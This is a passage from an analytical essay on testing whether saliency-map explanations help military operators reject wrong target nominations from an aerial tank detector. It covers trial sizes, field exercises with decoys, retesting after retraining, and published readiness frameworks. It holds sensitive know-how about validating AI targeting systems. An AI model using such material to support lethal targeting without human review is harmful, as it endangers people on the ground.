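Here m is the number of judgments per operator and ρ is the correlation between judgments by the same operator. If each operator judges 20 wrong nominations and ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 0.1 × 19 = 2.9. Each group then needs about 569 judgments, which takes 29 operators.

| Fall in wrong nominations accepted | Independent judgments per group | Operators per group |
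|---|---:|---:|
| 20% to 10% | 196 | 29 |
| 10% to 5% | 432 | 63 |
| 5% to 2.5% | 903 | 131 |

Each row halves the operators' error rate, but the better they already are, the harder it is to prove that the map helps them.

These numbers depend heavily on ρ, which nobody knows in advance. The education paper reports that most such correlations are between 0 and 0.2. For the fall from 20% to 10%, that range means 10 to 48 operators per group, so the army should measure ρ in a small pilot study. Having each operator judge more nominations helps only up to a point. With ρ at 0.1, the trial would need about 20 operators per group however many nominations each one judged.

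The pictures need to vary too. If every operator judges the same 20 wrong nominations, the trial shows only that the map helps with those 20 pictures.

The other half of the claim, that operators don't reject more right nominations, needs a larger trial. Finding no significant difference wouldn't prove it, because a small trial can easily miss a serious harm. The army has to decide beforehand how much harm it would tolerate. Suppose operators reject 10% of right nominations without the map and the army will accept no more than 15% with it. If the map really makes no difference, the trial has an 80% chance of ruling out a larger rise when n is

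(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.05² ≈ 565 per group

If one nomination in ten is wrong, an operator who judges 20 wrong ones will also judge 180 right ones. With the same correlation, each group needs about 60 operators, twice as many as for the first half of the claim. Making half the nominations wrong could save time, but the trial should keep errors about as common as they will be in use, because people may check less carefully when a system is nearly always right.

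The claim fails if wrong acceptances don't fall significantly, or if the trial can't rule out a rise of more than five percentage points in rejections of correct nominations. It also fails if the plain box helps as much as the map, although the army would then have a simpler tool that works. If the trial fails, the army can't yet rely on the map, but the map may still be useful, because a trial with 80% power misses a real improvement of the expected size one time in five.

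The operators in the trial should have the same training, screens and time limits as the people who will use the detector in action. EASA advises that explanations be concise when time is short. It gives time-critical situations as an example of when an explanation should come after the decision, because a real-time explanation would bring no benefit. A trial with a ten-second limit might well show that the heat map brings no benefit in real time either.

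### From the laboratory to the field

*Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* recommends running a model in shadow mode before deployment, so that it processes live data but nobody acts on its output. The army could run the detector this way during a real surveillance mission, with no link to any weapon, and have a separate team judge the targets it nominates. Analysts could later compare those judgments with better pictures or reports from the ground.

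Shadow mode doesn't test how an enemy would respond to the system, so the army also needs exercises against an opposing force that has studied the system. That force might put out inflatable tanks. If the network nominates one as a target, the map could accurately show that it relied on the rubber turret, and this accurate explanation might make operators more confident in the wrong nomination.

In an exercise, operators work in teams and copy each other's habits, so the sample size should be counted in teams. Suppose each team judges 100 wrong nominations and the correlation within a team is 0.05. The design effect is 1 + 0.05 × 99 = 5.95, and detecting a fall from 20% to 10% takes 12 teams with the map and 12 without. Few armies could spare 24 trained teams for one exercise, but they could combine results from several if the detector and the rules stayed the same.

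Several results here would defeat the claim, even after a good laboratory trial. The benefit might disappear in bad weather or when operators are tired, and decoys might make the map harmful. Operators might also stop looking at the map after the first day, which software can detect by recording when they open it. If the map slows decisions so much that teams lose real targets, the second half of the claim fails in practice.

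### After every update

Retraining can change both the network's labels and what it bases them on. *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* requires a deployed system to return to Level 7 or earlier after any change. That is stricter than the original scale, but developers test explanations at Level 6. A retrained detector could therefore pass its accuracy tests at Level 7 and return to service with an explanation map that nobody has checked against the new weights.

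An army that retrains its model every week can't repeat a trial with 120 operators each time. But before releasing each version, it can rerun the faithfulness and stability tests, which need only computers and a fixed set of pictures. If the results stay within limits it set in advance, the earlier trial is still reasonable evidence. If they don't, or if many small updates have accumulated, it should repeat at least part of the trial.

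As another check, instructors can add known wrong nominations to regular practice sessions and record what share the operators accept. The army should suspend the claim if that share returns to what it was without the map, if the map fails a faithfulness test after an update, or if nobody can tell which version a unit was using.

All five steps also have to be right, because a strong trial with operators can't make up for testing the wrong version of the network. If an assessor is 95% confident in each step, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 25%. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* treats confidence separately for different types of step in the argument, such as dividing a claim into parts or linking it to evidence.

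### What other purposes require

An explanation that fails this test might still be useful for something else. In *Interpretability requirements*, Ward distinguishes projects that need to explain accidents afterwards for legal reasons from projects that can't allow an accident and so need to predict the model's behaviour.

Debugging requires the least evidence, because developers can check each explanation before acting on it. To justify the method, a company could plant faults in several networks and measure how quickly developers find them with and without the maps. If the maps don't help developers find faults faster, the method has failed even for this purpose. Ward and Habli would start collecting such evidence early, since explanations can reveal gaps in the data before the model is finished.

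Before a detector is deployed, legal reviewers need to know how it behaves in general. A map explaining the label on one photograph is useful mainly for suggesting which claims to test. It can't show, for example, that the detector never labels a lorry as a tank because the lorry is driving in a convoy. Reviewers could test that claim by having software remove the other vehicles from thousands of pictures and counting how often the label changes. One clear case would disprove it. To claim instead that the error is rare, they would need a measured rate, and the rule of three gives the minimum number of trials.

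Live use, where operators can't make such checks, requires all five steps.

After a strike, investigators have plenty of time but depend on good records. EASA expects recording to start automatically, no later than the system itself, and to capture enough to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs. It also expects a record of the system's interactions with its user, including voice communications or images of the workstation where necessary. An aircraft can carry the data in crashworthy memory, but a drone that explodes on its target would have to transmit the data first, which jamming may prevent.

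With the recorded picture and the exact version of the network, investigators can repeat the original decision and change one thing at a time. If the replay doesn't reproduce the recorded output, they are explaining a different event and should discard the explanation. EASA's recording requirements serve official safety investigations, which aim to prevent accidents, not to establish who was responsible. An explanation might show a military court why the software labelled a bus as a tank, but the court would also need to know what the operator saw and had time to check.

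### Narrower claims for strategic advice

The trial with operators works because testers know which nominations are wrong. Nuclear crises have no agreed right answers, so an army can't use such a trial to show that an explanation helps leaders reject bad strategic recommendations.

It can test narrower claims, such as whether linking each statement in a summary to its source helps officers catch errors. The planted-error test suggested earlier for the Swedish planning assistant would also work for a summary of intelligence reports. If officers miss 40% of the errors without links and 20% with them, the same formula requires about 79 independent judgments per group. With ten planted errors per officer and a correlation of 0.1 between each officer's judgments, about 15 officers per group would be enough.

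EASA says a useful explanation might include sources. In its example, two pilots need to know whether they are using the same weather data, because different sources can give different values. Knowing the source would be at least as important to a president who reads that three agencies agree when all three are relying on one informant.

A linked report can support a sentence even if the assistant didn't get the sentence from it. Researchers can test for this by removing the report from the file and running the assistant again. If the same sentence returns with a link to another report, the first report may not have been the source. They would have to check for duplicates first, since several reports may contain the same fact.

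Source tracing can miss serious omissions, because a summary can have a good source for every sentence and still leave out the one report that matters. Testers can measure this by adding an important report to the file and checking whether the summary conveys it. Neither test would show that a recommendation to raise the alert level is wise. Armed forces should describe the tool as a way to check facts, and should not claim to have a proven explanation for the recommendation itself.

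### Three published frameworks

No published framework includes this whole chain of evidence, but three of them contain parts of it.

Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, propose an AI readiness framework for defence. Browne is a US Air Force test pilot and Bailey teaches at the National Intelligence University in Washington. To cover what ordinary technology readiness levels miss, their framework has five gates:

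- Alignment asks whether the system stays within its commanders' goals and rules.
- Justified confidence asks whether tests support trust in it.
- Governance covers oversight, records and version control.
- Data readiness covers the data for training and testing.
- Human readiness covers users' training, procedures and understanding.

This framework is broader than the ordinary scale, and its independent assessment team is a good idea. But its treatment of explanation is weak. A system with an explanation module, such as a heat map, would score higher than an opaque system that performs equally well, even without evidence that the module is faithful or helps anyone. If a system performs well but nobody can explain it, leaders may waive the explanation requirement, provided they do so knowingly.

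Browne and Bailey also suggest that engineers might prove mathematically that a weapon won't fire unless it classifies the target as hostile with more than 99% confidence. Such a proof would be valuable against software bugs but would offer little protection if the confidence were wrong, as it was in the Air Force's experimental targeting model.

*Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* requires developers who need explanations to build and validate the explanation methods alongside the model at Level 6. They must then test whether the methods faithfully interpret the model's decisions in the context of the users' tasks. This covers the most important requirements, but the paper doesn't specify a test or a pass mark.

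EASA's paper is the most detailed of the three. It separates what developers and investigators need from what users need. Users should be able to judge from an explanation whether a decision or action is appropriate, which is close to the army's claim about its operators. The paper also requires explanations to be valid. It suggests ways to meet most of its requirements on explanations for users, but none for meeting the validity requirement.

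| | Is the explanation faithful? | Does it help users? | What happens after a change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browne and Bailey | No test; having an explanation module improves the score | Training, exercises and surveys of users' understanding | Monitoring, with reassessment if a new type of failure appears |
| *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* | Test at Level 6 | Test in the context of users' tasks | Return to Level 7 or earlier |
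| EASA | Explanations must be valid, with no stated method | Users must be able to judge the output | Requirements on confidence, monitoring and recording apply again |

EASA suggests that users who trust a system may accept less detailed explanations, while those with little trust may want more. This is probably true of what users ask for, but the advice would need care in a military system, because an operator who already trusts the detector too much may be the one who most needs a reason to doubt it.

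Civil aviation is also an easier setting. An airliner's landing software doesn't face an enemy who repaints the runway to deceive it, and regulators can collect data from a great many similar flights. Even so, the civil rules are unfinished. EASA has proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that public comments had closed in March and the agency had not yet responded to them. A second proposal, for particular areas of aviation, is still to come. In June the agency also released a draft of its next concept paper, which it says extends the guidance to advanced automation and to systems that learn by trial and error.

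### Is this too slow for a war?

Browne and Bailey accept that testing an AI system may take thousands of simulated missions, slow its deployment and cost a lot. They think the consequences of failure in combat justify this. For wartime, they suggest faster procedures that keep the essential checks, but they don't specify which checks those are.

The laboratory trial would take each operator a little over half an hour, or about 67 hours in total, if 120 operators each judged 200 nominations at ten seconds apiece. An army could use fewer operators by having everyone work both with and without the map. To detect the fall from 20% to 10%, it could then use about 18 operators instead of 58, if each judged ten wrong nominations in each condition and the map helped everyone about equally. But operators may remember what they learned from the map and do better without it afterwards.

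Most of the expense comes from collecting realistic pictures with known answers and running exercises with whole teams, and an army at war will want to skip both. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* suggests that industry committees could reduce the work by standardising parts of an argument. If experts agreed on a good test of faithfulness for aerial image detectors, each new programme would only have to show that the test suited its detector and that it had run the test properly. The standard would need regular revision, because suppliers might learn to pass the test without improving their explanations.

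An army doesn't have to delay a detector that saves soldiers' lives just because nobody has proved that its heat map works. It can argue for the detector from its test record alone and leave the map off the screen. But it shouldn't count on operators to catch errors with the map's help before anyone has shown that they can. Keeping an unproven map on the screen can also do harm, since explanations have made some users accept more wrong advice.

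A system can need less evidence if its use is limited. In a paper for a regional conference of aviation regulators, EASA (2026) says that tools may need no qualification if people fully and independently verify their output. A detector could meet this condition if it only set the order in which analysts viewed pictures, and they still searched every picture completely. Searching only the areas it flagged wouldn't be enough. Browne and Bailey would allow limited use of a system with poor explainability, and would let commanders field a detector with a warning against using it in certain conditions.

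A more interpretable design can make faithfulness easier to show. Ward and Habli describe a system from Google DeepMind that uses two networks to diagnose eye disease. The first turns a scan into a map of the tissues, and the second makes a diagnosis from that map. Doctors can inspect the map, which resembles a step in their own work. A tank detector could similarly use one network to outline tracks, turrets and barrels and another to choose a label from the outlines alone. The second network then couldn't respond directly to mud in the image.

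Ward and Habli consider the eye system's explanation faithful by definition, because the map is part of the calculation. That is true of the overall sequence of steps, but doctors still don't know how either network produces its output. The tank detector's first network might draw a turret where there was only mud, and the second might give too much weight to the barrel. Operators could at least compare the outline with the picture, but the army would still need a trial to find out whether operators with ten seconds to look would notice a turret that isn't there.
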